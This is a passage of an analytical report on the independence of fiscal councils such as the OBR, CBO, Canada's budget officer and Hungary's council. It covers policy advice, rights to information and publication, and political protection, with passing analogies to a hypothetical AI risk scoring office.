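If an office estimates that raising the pension age would save £10 billion a year, a critic has to find a fault in the data or the method. But if it recommends doing so, anyone who would rather tax high earners can fairly reply that economists have no special authority over that choice. Readers may also suspect that the office picks its assumptions to support its advice.

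The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 19 May records Douglas Elmendorf, the CBO director whom a new majority replaced in 2015, defending the norm to British MPs. When people told him that nobody had elected him, he agreed and said that was why the CBO never recommends a policy. When party leaders asked whether they could do something, he said it was up to them.

### A habit at the CBO

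No law bars the CBO from making policy recommendations, and the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 even calls for a yearly report that discusses alternative levels of taxes and spending. Alice Rivlin, the economist who became the CBO's first director in 1975, began the practice of not making recommendations, and her successors have continued it.

Rivlin avoided giving policy advice, but her office could still be tough on proposals. A Congress controlled by Democrats had appointed her, and the CBO later published what people saw as a very negative review of proposals by President Carter, also a Democrat. Elmendorf recalled that members of Congress were surprised that the office had meant what it said about independence.

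The CBO makes no recommendations by habit, and a future director could change that without asking anybody. But the habit leaves the CBO free to analyse any policy it likes. It regularly publishes volumes of options for reducing the deficit, including very unpopular ones such as raising the retirement age. A typical entry describes the change, estimates its effect on the budget, and gives the main arguments for and against it.

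These volumes let a member of Congress who wants to save money find a costed proposal without having to trust a lobbyist. But CBO staff decide which options go in, and a volume about cutting the deficit will always be more useful to people who want to cut it. Listing arguments for and against every option can also make a poor idea look as respectable as a good one.

### A legal bar at the OBR

The OBR's restraint comes from statute and goes much further than the CBO's. Under section 5 of the 2011 Act, the OBR must take account of any government policy relevant to its work, but "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". The section forbids the analysis on which a recommendation would rest, though it does not mention recommendations themselves. The OBR therefore cannot produce anything like the CBO's volumes of options.

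The bar, as the OBR interprets it, rules out several things that other councils publish:

- Costings of opposition policies. The OBR's *Are you allowed to scrutinise and certify opposition party manifesto policies* answers its own question with a plain no, because the Act limits the office to the current policies of the current government.
- Menus of options. The Dutch CPB publishes booklets called "Promising policies", which list measures that might, for example, increase the number of people in work, with the rough effect of each.
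- A "standstill" projection, which shows what it would cost to keep public services as they are while the population changes. Ireland's council publishes one. Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB who led the latest external review of the OBR, suggested that the office do the same, and found it uncomfortable with the idea.
- Marks for the government's long-term plans. John Grady, a Labour MP, asked whether the OBR could say if the Treasury's response to its long-term report was credible. Tom Josephs of the OBR replied that this would be a big step away from its legal role and might draw it into politics.

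It isn't always clear what the bar covers. Josephs told MPs that the OBR had shown how different choices on the state pension age would affect the public finances, as part of its analysis of long-term risks. Those choices look a lot like alternative policies. The OBR seems to have more room when it presents something as a risk or a scenario than as a proposal.

### Councils that give advice

Many fiscal councils do recommend policies. The table shows how common this is in each of the four types of council that Caldera Sánchez and colleagues identified.

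| Type of council | Examples | Share that make recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Small councils that check budget rules | Ireland, Sweden, France | Over 90% |
| Medium-sized councils | Spain, Italy | 65–90% |
| Parliamentary budget offices | US, Canada, Korea | Under 10% |
| Official forecasters | UK, Netherlands | Under 10% |

Councils that have a role in producing official figures don't give policy advice, while councils without one do. One explanation is that producing official figures already gives an office a lot of influence, so adding advice would look like an attempt to govern. Advice would also create a conflict of interest, because an official forecaster that had recommended a tax rise could make it look necessary by forecasting a larger deficit. A small council without an official role doesn't have this power, and it would have little to offer beyond commentary if it couldn't say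 that the government should change course.

Caldera Sánchez and colleagues note that advice from small councils mostly concerns compliance with budget rules, so a council is more likely to say that the deficit should come down than to say which benefit to cut. Chile's council may propose corrective measures when the government looks likely to miss its target, and it also gave opinions on the country's pandemic spending. Sweden's council has a wider remit that extends to growth and employment, which gives it more chances to come into conflict with the finance minister.

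Spain gives the advice of its fiscal council, AIReF, some legal force through a rule known as "comply or explain". A public body that departs from a recommendation in one of AIReF's reports has to give its reasons, though elected politicians still make the decision. The rule reaches well beyond the central government, since AIReF also monitors regional and local finances, which take up almost half its staff resources.

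How well comply or explain works depends on the quality of the explanations. The UK has a weaker version, in which the Treasury must respond to the OBR's long-term report but the report contains no recommendations to accept or reject. One year the Treasury wrote about 100 pages, but Van Geest described the usual reply as five pages that people find superficial. An evasive ministry can satisfy Spain's rule with a similarly superficial reply, unless parliament or the press takes an interest. In 2022 the EU's fiscal councils asked for "effective implementation" of comply or explain, which suggests that some governments were treating it as a formality.

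### Does silence protect an office?

The cases in earlier sections give little evidence that avoiding policy advice protects an office, because in each one the objection was to the office's numbers. The CBO had made no policy recommendation when 116 members of the House voted to abolish its costing unit in 2017. Kevin Page's office in Canada had estimated the cost of a war, without saying whether to fight it, when the Library of Parliament cut its budget. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over a count of jobs.

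Giving no policy advice has not protected the OBR from political attack either. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, complained in January 2026 of a body "effectively dictating to elected politicians what they should or should not do", according to *Don't abolish the OBR* (Eaton, 2026). His party's economic spokesman, Robert Jenrick, ruled out abolition the following month. From the left, Haigh (2026), a Labour MP whose party was in power, argued in *The OBR is throttling Britain's economy* that the office's design encourages cuts and short-termism.

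Van Geest blamed the OBR's position in the system. The OBR both makes the official forecast and judges whether the government will meet its budget rules, so newspapers report that it has left the Chancellor no room, even though the Chancellor chose the rules. In the Netherlands, different bodies do the two jobs. If the spending ceiling is 200 and the government is on course to spend 202, the CPB only reports the 202, and the Council of State decides whether the breach is acceptable. Van Geest thought she had the easier job when she ran the CPB.

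David Miles, the OBR's economist, explained why the verdict on the budget rules attracts so much attention. A forecast that the government will beat its target by £5 billion might mean a 51 percent chance of success, and a forecast that it will miss by £5 billion might mean 49 percent. The difference is trivial when the government spends about £1.5 trillion a year, but the first forecast counts as a pass and the second as a failure. An AI risk scoring office would have the same problem if a law set a maximum acceptable score. Even if the office refused to say whether a developer should release a system, people would treat a score just over the limit as a ban.

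Giving no advice may still help an office survive an attack. Senior members of both parties defended the CBO in 2017, and they might not have done so if it had spent forty years telling them which programmes to cut. People who spoke privately to van Geest's reviewers described the OBR as independent and impartial. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody can observe a CBO that gave advice. The councils in Ireland and Sweden do give advice and have also survived, though they are smaller and their numbers matter less.

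### When a policy looks unsound

The main objection to the norm is that an office may foresee a serious mistake and have to keep quiet about it. The OBR has projected for years that UK debt will eventually rise without limit under current policies. John Glen, a Conservative MP and former Treasury minister, complained that it could describe a severe scenario but had no licence to suggest a remedy.

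In practice the OBR can say a lot about fiscal policy without recommending specific measures. Its latest long-term report consists of scenarios, and the *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (2026) explains that a 2022 change to the OBR's remit gave it more discretion over the contents. The *FRS 2026 slides* (2026) compare immediate, phased and delayed action. They conclude that some action is probably necessary in nearly all cases, that acting earlier makes the adjustment smaller, and that relying mainly on tax rises would probably have growing economic costs. The slides are therefore not neutral about delay, but they do not choose the measures.

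The OBR is much more restricted than the Dutch CPB when the government's plans are implausible, because it has to base its forecasts on them. Van Geest described how the Dutch government set aside money for a rapid increase in defence spending, and the CPB forecast a lower figure because it doubted that the ministry could hire the people and buy the equipment in time. When a government plans to freeze school spending while the number of pupils rises, the CPB can work out how many more children each teacher would have. By questioning assumptions and showing consequences, the CPB can comment on government plans without recommending anything, and the OBR could do more of the same.

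### The judgements inside an estimate

Critics also question whether any office stays neutral. Lydia Prieg of the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, argued in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 17 March that every modelling choice involves a value judgement. Published estimates of almost any effect vary, and the OBR tends to pick from the middle of the range. This sounds neutral but makes the forecast slow to reflect new ideas. Ben Clift, a political economist who has written a book about the OBR, added that many of the key economic assumptions depend on one or two people and would change somewhat if those people were replaced.

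Productivity is the most important example. The OBR has cut its estimate of long-run productivity growth five times since 2010, from a little over 2 percent a year to 1 percent. Miles defended the slow pace, saying it made sense to wait for clearer evidence before making a change with large effects on the public finances. Waiting is reasonable, but it is still a policy choice, and it meant that successive governments planned their budgets on growth that did not happen.

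The OBR also has to decide which effects are big enough to count, and it considers a reform's effect on the economy's capacity only if it expects the reform to change output by at least 0.1 percent after five years. Suppose the economy is worth £3 trillion a year and the government collects 37 percent of it in tax. A reform that raised output by 0.09 percent would bring in about £1 billion a year, and the OBR would leave all of it out of the forecast. Josephs explained that small measures had been taking up a lot of staff time, and that their effects often vanished when governments failed to deliver them. But Clift suspects that some plans never leave the Treasury because officials expect a poor score. If he is right, the OBR's threshold influences policy even though the OBR makes no recommendations.

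This objection weakens the claim that giving no advice makes an office neutral, but it does not show that the office may as well give advice. The 2011 Act requires the OBR to explain its main assumptions in each report. Readers can test an assumption about productivity against later data, but they cannot test in the same way whether pensioners or workers should bear the cost of an ageing population.

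### Proposals to change the OBR's bar

Few people want the OBR to start recommending policies, but several want it to be able to analyse alternatives. Elmendorf supported letting MPs ask the office to compare ways of dealing with long-term debt. Ruth Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation, a think tank on living standards, saw some advantage in letting the office cost parties' plans before an election if they wanted it to, but warned that this might politicise it.

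HM Treasury (2015) considered whether the OBR should cost opposition policies and recommended leaving the law unchanged. It argued that the OBR's narrow remit was one of its strengths and that costing opposition policies could damage its credibility. It also argued that the civil servants who produce the costings the OBR checks would have a conflict of interest, because they work for the government of the day and would be costing its opponents' plans. The review suggested giving outsiders better data and tools to do the work themselves.

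Van Geest's review reached the same view on manifestos, although she is proud of the Dutch tradition. Costing manifestos in the Netherlands takes months and requires very detailed plans from the parties. She compared it to playing football against Germany, because a party can lose votes by doing badly but hardly ever wins any by doing well. The benefit comes after the election, when parties with costed plans find it easier to agree on a coalition, which British parties seldom need. The CPB had also existed for about 40 years before it began costing manifestos, so it had an established reputation when it took on that risk.

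Prieg would end the bar on policy advice by changing the OBR's job. The Treasury would make the official forecast again, and a committee of perhaps nine experts would criticise it in public. They could disagree among themselves, as members of Germany's Council of Economic Experts may. A Chancellor with some expert support could then go ahead with a policy without appearing to defy a single official number. Julian Jessop of the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs also wanted the forecast back in the Treasury, with an outside body to point out clear errors. According to Public Finance's *What role should the OBR play in the fiscal process?*, the Tony Blair Institute proposed a smaller change, in which the Treasury would publish a second forecast that included more speculative gains from its policies.

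Defenders answer that the OBR has no veto to remove. According to Wired-Gov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*, a House of Lords committee made this point in April 2026 and added that ministers who believe in a policy may adopt it whatever the OBR's score. Glen thought this unrealistic, because since the market turmoil of 2022 a Chancellor who defies the OBR suffers heavy political damage. Curtice replied more persuasively that the OBR's forecasts have on average been too optimistic, so a reform meant to free Chancellors from its pessimism would address the wrong problem. The Treasury Committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) sided with the defenders and rejected fundamental reform.

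Grady suggested that the government set out several ways of stabilising the debt, without committing itself to any of them, and that the OBR test them, so that the OBR would not choose the options. Van Geest thought this divided the responsibilities properly, and Elmendorf called it reasonable. Parliament would probably still have to amend the Act, since options that ministers had not adopted would count as alternative policies. The OBR would also depend on the government to include options that ministers disliked. The CPB deals with that problem by choosing the measures for its booklets itself and making sure that some appeal to each kind of party.

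## The case for rights to information and to publish

A minister can make a fiscal council useless by withholding the figures it needs or by announcing a policy before the council has seen it. Even a head with a fifteen-year term and a guaranteed budget cannot cost a defence contract without knowing what the government has agreed to buy. People who make this case therefore put first the legal rights to obtain information and to publish results, whether or not anybody has asked for them.

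The finance ministry always starts with more information than the fiscal council, because it writes the plans and keeps the records. More money for the council does not remove that advantage, so under the OECD principles the law should guarantee the council access to information.

### What each office can demand

| | OBR | CBO | Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can demand | All government information it may reasonably need, with explanations | Any available material the director finds necessary | Any information its mandate requires |
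| From whom | Ministers and departments | Departments, agencies and regulators | Departments and corporations the state owns |
| Main limits | Any law that restricts disclosure | Tax records, for most purposes | Personal data, legal advice, cabinet papers and tax records |
| What the law provides after a refusal | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Written reasons, and a right to notify Parliament |

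Section 9 of the 2011 Act gives the OBR its right to information. The office can require anyone who holds government information to explain it, which is useful because a ministry's spreadsheet may mean little to people who don't know the assumptions behind it.

The three laws also differ over who decides what information an office needs. In the US, the CBO's director decides. In Canada, a department can refuse a request because it thinks the officer's mandate does not require the information. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (2017) pointed out this weakness while Parliament was debating the present law.

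In practice the CBO gets most of its data by asking for it. The Congressional Budget Office (2021) told Congress that it had good relations with most agencies, but that delays were more common when it was estimating the cost of a proposal the agency opposed. For confidential records it usually signed a formal agreement, and it had more than 20 in force. Each took 5 to 60 hours of staff time, but the wait could range from less than a month to five years. The agreements typically lasted three to five years, so four to seven would come up for renewal in an average year, and each renewal gave an agency another chance to stall. Some also specified which topics the CBO could study with the data, which gave the agency some control over the research.

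Congress tried to strengthen the CBO's access to agency information in 2024. The original statute let agencies withhold material if disclosure "would be a violation of law". Supporters of a change argued in House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Budget Office (CBO) Data Sharing Act* that this wording caused confusion and that CBO staff had to keep explaining their legal powers to agencies. U.S. Congress' *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* (2024) removed the exception. Agencies must now provide the material "with or without written agreement", as long as the CBO keeps it as confidential as the agency would have to. A later law can narrow this right only by referring to it specifically. A second law, described in Social Security Administration's *President Signs S. 1549, the “Congressional Budget Office Data Access Act”* (2024), lets agencies give the CBO personal records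 without the consent of the people concerned.

The new laws still leave gaps. Tax records have their own confidentiality rules, which is why the CBO lost its student loan data. In *Statement on Signing the Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act*, President Biden (2024) also wrote that he understood the first law to leave in place the "accommodation process", in which the executive branch and Congress negotiate how to share sensitive material. An agency could cite that statement to justify a slow negotiation. The CBO has no procedure of its own for making an agency hand over data, so it would have to complain to Congress, which can subpoena documents or threaten the agency's budget. A majority from the President's party may not want to do either, especially if the missing data would make the President's plans look expensive.

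### Kevin Page in the Federal Court

Canada best shows how much a legal right to information helps, because its budget officer went to court over one. At the time, the law entitled the officer to "free and timely access" to financial or economic data the office needed. When departments refused, the office sometimes posted their letters on its website.

Canada's 2012 federal budget included C$5.2 billion of spending cuts. Thomas Mulcair, the leader of the opposition, asked Kevin Page, the parliamentary budget officer, whether the savings were achievable and what would happen if they were not. Some departments had already failed to answer Page's general requests for information, and at least two ministers had told Parliament that he was exceeding his mandate. In November 2012 Page asked the Federal Court whether his mandate covered an analysis of the savings, and whether he could request departments'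 plans for staff cuts.

The government's lawyers and the Speakers of both Houses took no position on either question. They argued that the court should not answer them, because the officer belonged to Parliament and Parliament runs its own affairs.

Justice Sean Harrington rejected the argument about Parliament in his ruling of 22 April 2013, after Page had left office (Federal Court, 2013). He held that Parliament had created the post so that any member could get independent analysis, even when a government had a majority and strict party discipline. A majority that disliked this could change the law but not ignore it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1989 that the Auditor General could not sue over withheld documents, because he could report the refusal to Parliament instead. Harrington thought the budget officer's position differed because the officer was acting for a single member, whom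 the law was meant to protect from the majority.

Harrington still dismissed the case. Page had never asked a department for the data on Mulcair's behalf, so no department had refused and the questions were hypothetical. Harrington wrote that Page should have trusted his own reading of the law and demanded the information. If a deputy minister (the senior official in a department) had refused, the court could have reviewed that decision. Page had apparently held back because he wanted to look neutral.

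Both sides could claim some success. Mulcair declared victory, and *Global News* reported his prediction that nobody would need to sue again. According to *Enter the librarian* in *Maclean's*, the officer's staff announced that they would now formally request the data. But by then the budget was more than a year old, and Parliament had long since voted on it. A right to information that has to be established in court is of little use when legislators need a score within weeks.

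A parliamentary committee seems to have achieved more than the judge. In March 2015 the committee that oversaw the Library adopted a procedure that let the officer report refusals to a parliamentary committee, which could order the documents itself. The budget office reported that departments complied more often afterwards.

The 2017 reform gave the budget officer a right to more kinds of information but made that right harder to enforce. Departments had sometimes refused requests because the information was not "financial or economic data", and the new law covers information of any kind. But the 2015 procedure applied to an officer of the Library, and the budget officer no longer belonged to the Library. The bill also contained a clause to stop the officer from referring questions to the Federal Court, as Page had done. Under the Government of Canada's *Parliament of Canada Act* (1985),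 a deputy minister who refuses a request must now justify the refusal in writing, and the officer may notify the Speakers or a committee, but the Act does not require the Speakers or the committee to act.

Getting information about defence has been a persistent problem. The Department of National Defence used to refuse procurement data on security grounds, although the law had no security exception and nothing prevented the office's staff from getting clearance. In May 2026 the new officer, Annette Ryan, had requests pending with the same department, though not refused, while she was estimating the cost of Canada's defence plans, according to Unpublished's *Budget watchdog says key details missing in Liberal government’s fiscal plans* (2026). She also found few details on whether departments were on course for about C$8.6 billion of savings that year, similar to what Mulcair wanted to know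 in 2012.

### The tax cuts of September 2022

British ministers did not withhold data in September 2022. They left the OBR out altogether.

Kwasi Kwarteng became Chancellor on 6 September 2022, under the new Prime Minister, Liz Truss. The OBR sent him a draft forecast that day and offered to update it for whatever he planned to announce, but he did not take up the offer. On 23 September he announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year by 2026–27, the largest package in decades, without an OBR forecast. The government called the event a "growth plan" rather than a Budget.

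This was legal because the 2011 Act did not tie the OBR's two yearly forecasts to particular announcements, and the OBR still had time to publish both before April.

The pound fell to a record low against the dollar within days, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to protect pension funds. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the tax cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

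It is hard to say how much of this the missing forecast caused. Lenders would probably have disliked large tax cuts paid for by borrowing even with an OBR forecast, and forced selling by pension funds made the fall in bond prices much worse. But the missing forecast left investors to guess how much the government would need to borrow, and suggested that ministers did not want to know.

Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which came into force on 15 October that year. The Act requires the Treasury to request an OBR forecast before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the Commons. If the Treasury does not, the OBR must publish a costing as soon as is reasonably practicable, without needing anyone's permission.

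The threshold is 1 percent of GDP, or roughly £30 billion. Kwarteng's tax cuts were well above it. A government cannot avoid it by splitting up a package, because measures count together even if ministers announce them at different times.

The rule still has several weaknesses:

- A government could announce a permanent tax cut of £25 billion without a forecast, which is more than the whole of the headroom left in October 2026.
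- The Charter for Budget Responsibility, a document that the Treasury writes, sets the threshold. The Treasury has to publish a draft of any change 28 days in advance and win a vote in the Commons, but a government with a majority could do both.
- The Act exempts temporary emergency measures but does not name anyone to decide what counts as an emergency. The help with energy bills that Truss announced in the same month would probably have qualified, at a cost of tens of billions of pounds.
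- The Act requires the Treasury to make its request before the announcement. It does not itself require the OBR to have finished the forecast by then, and leaves such details to the Charter.

The useful part of the Act is the OBR's duty to publish a costing even when the Chancellor bypasses it. A Chancellor gains much less from avoiding the OBR if its costing will appear a few weeks later, with a letter to MPs explaining why it is late. The Act would not have stopped Kwarteng, since the OBR cannot block a policy, and exposing the missing forecast would have added little because people noticed it at the time.

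### Spending pressures the OBR had not heard about

An office can also take part in a Budget without getting all the relevant information. In July 2024, a few weeks after Labour won the general election, Rachel Reeves told the Commons that the Treasury had found £22 billion of spending pressures for that year which the previous government had not funded. The same day, Richard Hughes, then chair of the OBR, opened a review of what the Treasury had told his staff while they prepared the March 2024 forecast.

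The OBR reported on 30 October that the Treasury had known of about £9.5 billion of net pressure on departments' budgets and had not disclosed it. With that information, the OBR would have made a materially different forecast of departmental spending. The OBR did not endorse the £22 billion figure, which covered a later period and included decisions taken after March.

Section 9 already entitled the OBR to the figures and to an explanation of them, but the OBR had not asked for them because it did not know they existed. A right of access alone works well for an auditor who knows what the files should contain, but badly for a forecaster who depends on a ministry to mention that something has changed.

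The review made ten recommendations, and Reeves accepted all of them. Their main effect is that the Treasury shares its own view of the pressures on departments as part of each forecast, without having to be asked. The arrangement still depends on the honesty of Treasury officials, but an official who left something out would now be breaking an explicit commitment.

Hunt, who had been Chancellor in March 2024, complained that the OBR had not asked former ministers for their side and that it published the review on the day of Reeves's first Budget, when the findings helped her case against his party. Hughes replied that the review was about information from officials, not the conduct of ministers. The dispute shows how easily the date of a report can look like a political choice.

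### Publishing in its own name, on a known date

An office that has the data also needs the right to publish its findings. Under the 2011 Act the OBR must publish its main reports itself and lay them before Parliament, and it sends the Treasury a copy. A ministry that wanted to suppress a report would have to get the OBR to break the law. If the Treasury published the forecasts instead, officials could shorten a paragraph or delay a chapter without readers knowing.

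Canada's law also guards against politicians hiding the scores they request. The budget officer must publish a costing one business day after giving it to the member or committee that asked for it. In 2017 the office worried that even this delay would allow leaks. The rule is weaker for election promises. A party can ask for a confidential costing before an election and withdraw the request before the report arrives, and the officer must then keep both the request and the estimate secret. Voters therefore see costings only of the promises that parties decide to announce. The CBO also gives members early estimates of draft bills, which stay confidential until the bill is public. This lets legislators fix an expensive proposal quietly, which is probably worth the loss of openness.

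Fixed publication dates protect an office because they make interference visible. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a ministry is holding up a report. If the office publishes at irregular times and would publish nothing in half of all months anyway, a month without a report raises that estimate only to about 18 percent. If the office has announced a date, and misses such dates for innocent reasons only 2 percent of the time, a missed date raises it to about 85 percent, and the ministry can expect questions that day.

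A fixed date also prevents the office from choosing when to publish. An office with that choice will be accused of helping one side, as the OBR was over its review, and a head who wants to please a minister can delay bad news until after a vote. The OECD principles recommend fixed release dates for this reason, and also recommend coordinating them with the government's publications.

The American jobs figures show the benefit of a fixed publication schedule. After President Trump fired the official in charge of them, everyone knew when the next monthly report was due, and it was no more favorable to him.

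The OBR has less control over when it publishes than its reputation suggests, because its main forecast comes out with the Budget and the Chancellor chooses the date of the Budget. The forecast that should have accompanied the tax cuts in autumn 2022 was scheduled for 23 November, moved to 31 October, and finally published on 17 November, as one Chancellor replaced another. Publishing everything at once also makes a mistake more damaging, which is partly why outsiders' early access to the November 2025 report did so much harm.

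### Choosing what to study

A right to publish is less useful if somebody else chooses the subjects. Under the OECD principles, a council should be able to produce reports on its own initiative and set its own work programme, within its mandate.

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer nearly lost the freedom to choose its own work in 2017. A bill would have required the Speakers of both Houses to approve the officer's annual work plan, with no deadline for their answer and no way to update the plan during the year. The officer would have needed their agreement to study a recession or a military deployment that began in the summer. Members could have requested cost estimates only for proposals they were considering making themselves, not for the government's. The officer pointed out that these limits would have prevented some of the office's best-known reports, including the one on the cost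 of F-35 fighter jets. Korea's was the only council the office knew of that needed a Speaker's approval for its plan.

Parliament dropped the worst of this. The law now requires the officer to consult the Speakers on the work plan but not to get their approval, allows the plan to be updated during the year, and lets any member ask for the cost of any proposal within Parliament's powers. Except for reports on the budget and similar government documents, the officer still has to list a subject in the plan before writing about it unprompted. The office published 28 reports, 17 additional analyses and 12 costing notes in 2025–26 (Parliamentary Budget Officer, 2026), so the plan does not seem to restrict the office much.

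### Where the rights stop

Nearly all of these rights are to information held by governments. The OBR can demand information from ministers and departments, but not from a bank or an oil company whose profits affect its tax forecast. Canada's law also covers state-owned corporations such as Canada Post and Via Rail, but not private firms. When a parliamentary committee asked the Canadian office to estimate the cost of a national drug insurance scheme, the office had to buy data "at significant cost".

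The CBO can use some confidential company data, such as the rebates that drug manufacturers pay to public health programs, which are among the most closely guarded figures in the industry. It gets these figures from the agency that runs the programs rather than from the companies. Separate laws require the companies to report to that agency, and the CBO has a right to the information the agency holds.

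An AI risk scoring office with the same rights would also be limited to what developers had already told the government, with no way to ask them for more. It could get developers' unpublished test results only if another law required companies to give them to a public body, or if the office had a power over private firms that none of these three councils has.

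## The case that law protects little without political support

All the safeguards in the earlier sections rest on laws, agreements or habits, and a government with enough votes can change any of them. Sceptics conclude that a fiscal council's safety depends on how much it is respected. In their view, politicians leave a council alone when attacking it would lose them allies, votes or the confidence of lenders, and the wording of the statute makes little difference.

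The CBO's history supports this case. Either House can dismiss its director without giving a reason, yet the office has lasted more than fifty years. In a 2020 OECD presentation, Scherie Nicol attributed this to strong leadership from the beginning, a commitment to non-partisan analysis and the early decision not to make recommendations. These were mostly choices by the people who ran the office, and Congress could not have secured them by statute.

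Fasone (2022), in *The Constitutional Role of Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Eurozone*, describes three models of a fiscal council that political scientists use. A "trustee" takes budget decisions itself, much as a central bank sets interest rates. An "agent" works for the government and under its control. An "orchestrator" has no power over the budget but draws the attention of parliament, the press and the public to it. Most fiscal councils in the EU, perhaps all, are orchestrators, so they depend on their reputation. Fasone argues that the most effective council is not necessarily one with a veto. Hungary has had councils both with and without a veto.

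### Hungary's first council

Hungary's parliament created a fiscal council in late 2008, just after the country took emergency loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the EU. The council began work in 2009, the founding date the OECD gives.

Hungary's fiscal council had unusually good legal protection. The President of the Republic, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office each nominated one member, and parliament elected all three for a single nine-year term. This was within the range of seven to ten years that looked like the sensible compromise between long and short terms. The chair was George Kopits, a former IMF economist, and the council had about thirty staff of its own, who made forecasts and estimated the cost of bills.

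Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the election of April 2010 with two-thirds of the seats, enough to change any law and the constitution too. The council then published a report criticising the government's budget policy. What followed took little more than a year:

1. In the budget for 2011, the majority took away nearly all of the council's money, and its staff had to leave.
2. At the end of 2010 the majority also changed the law on the council's membership, which ended the members' nine-year terms after less than two years.
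3. A new council took over in 2011. It consisted of the governor of the central bank, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair chosen by the President of the Republic. The first chair, Zsigmond Járai, had been finance minister in Orbán's first government. The new council had hardly any staff to make estimates of its own.
4. A new constitution, in force from January 2012, gave this much smaller body a veto over the annual budget.

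The sceptics' view, that law protects little without political support, fits the case better than Nicol's does. The council was less than two years old and had few defenders, and Fidesz, the governing party, had just won a landslide. Nicol's lesson is that a council's resources need protection from political interference, so that it can criticise a government without fear. But Fidesz could have repealed a funding guarantee as easily as it repealed the nine-year terms.

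EU law did not protect Kopits and his staff. The EU had no rules on fiscal councils in 2010, and the detailed independence rules it adopted in 2013 apply only to countries that use the euro, which Hungary does not. According to Fasone, Hungary is also one of three members not bound by the relevant article of the EU's 2012 fiscal treaty. The minimum standards in the 2024 directive came more than a decade too late to help them.

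Hungary's experience is relevant to Britain even though few parties ever win two-thirds of a parliament, because a British government needs only an ordinary majority in the Commons to repeal the 2011 Act. Repeal would also remove the OBR's legal right to information and the Treasury Committee's veto, though the House of Lords could delay it. British ministers have held this power since the OBR began and have not used it, so something other than the statute must be stopping them.

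### A veto in friendly hands

The new Hungarian council had more formal power than the CBO or the OBR has ever had. Under the constitution, parliament could adopt the annual budget only with the council's approval, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026). The council could withhold approval if the budget would push public debt above 50 percent of GDP, or increase debt already above that level.

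Gábor Horváth, the council's chair, has said that it could only check whether a budget met the formal debt rule, and could not weigh economic or tax policy. The rule also allowed large deficits. If debt is 75 percent of GDP and the economy, including inflation, grows by 7 percent in a year, the existing debt falls to about 70.1 percent of GDP. The government could then run a deficit of about 4.9 percent of GDP without raising the ratio. The council would have had no ground to veto that budget, even though the deficit is far above the EU's limit of 3 percent.

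No Hungarian budget is known to have failed for lack of the council's approval. The choice of members helps explain why. Mihály Varga, who joined the council when he became governor of the central bank in 2025, had been Orbán's finance minister for years and had written several of the budgets it approved.

| | 2009–2010 | 2011–July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Three, elected by parliament for nine years | Central bank governor, head of the State Audit Office, and a chair chosen by the President of the Republic | The same three posts |
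| Own analysts | About thirty | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Power over the budget | None, only published estimates and criticism | Veto under the debt rule (from 2012) | Opinion only |
| Conflict with the government | Open, and the council lost | No known veto | None so far |

The council with no power over the budget gave the government more trouble than the one that could block the budget. The evidence comes from a single country, but it counts against measuring a council's independence by its legal powers.

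### After the election of April 2026

Fidesz lost the April 2026 election to a new party, Tisza, which won two-thirds of the seats. On 13 July the new majority amended the constitution and abolished the council's veto. IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era* reports the government's argument that members appointed under Fidesz could otherwise have blocked its policies and perhaps triggered new elections. New elections were legally possible because the President may dissolve a parliament that has not passed a budget by the end of March.

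The finance minister, András Kármán, also introduced a bill that would improve the council's position. *Újabb ütést vitt be a Tisza* (Tóbiás 2026) reported that it would give the council its own budget line under parliament and move the government's deadline for submitting the budget to October. Fidesz governments used to submit the next year's budget in the spring, when forecasts for that year were little better than guesses.

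Tisza left the three members in their posts. In October 2026 they reviewed the new government's first budget and unanimously raised no fundamental objection, according to *Nem talált kivetnivalót a Magyar-kormány első költségvetésében a Költségvetési Tanács* (Székely, 2026). They found the growth forecast of 2.4 percent for 2027 close to market expectations. They noted that the deficit target of 4.9 percent would comply with EU law only if the EU approved Hungary's new medium-term plan, and that the deficit still had to fall below 3 percent. A mild opinion from members appointed by Tisza's opponents could mean that the budget was sound or that the members were being careful, and one opinion is not enough to tell which.

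Tisza's treatment of other institutions raises a harder problem for relying on legal protection. The July amendment also removed the President of the Republic and ended the terms of four Constitutional Court judges. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) defended such removals in principle, even though the Committee is a human rights watchdog. It argued that protection from dismissal is a means of preserving the rule of law and makes sense only while an office works independently. The argument concerned presidents and judges, but it applies equally to a fiscal council that a governing party has filled with allies, because a fixed term protects a compliant head as well as an honest one.

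The danger is that every new majority will call its predecessor's appointees pliant. The Helsinki Committee therefore asked the government to publish detailed reasons for each removal, to make it harder for a later majority to use the case as a precedent. Three of its lawyers later complained that the public had only five days to comment and that the official reasons were far too brief (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026, *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*).

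In August 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected petitions against the majority's amendments because they asked it to review the amendments' substance, which Hungarian law prohibits (Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026)). Nobody had challenged the end of the council's veto.

### Scores at moments of stress

Evidence from many countries could show whether Hungary is an exception. One test is how far scores on the OECD's independence index fall between the early "pinch points" in a council's life, as Caldera Sánchez and colleagues call them, and the later ones, which depend more on conduct than on statute.

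The pattern gives sceptics some support, but less than it appears to. In the index, a "moment of stress" is an occasion when pressure could occur, so the scores do not show what happened when it did. The questions also differ between events, and some are much easier than others. Almost every council has a founding law, while few have guaranteed multi-year funding, so a low score for an event can mean that a legal protection is missing rather than ignored.

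### Statistical studies of fiscal councils

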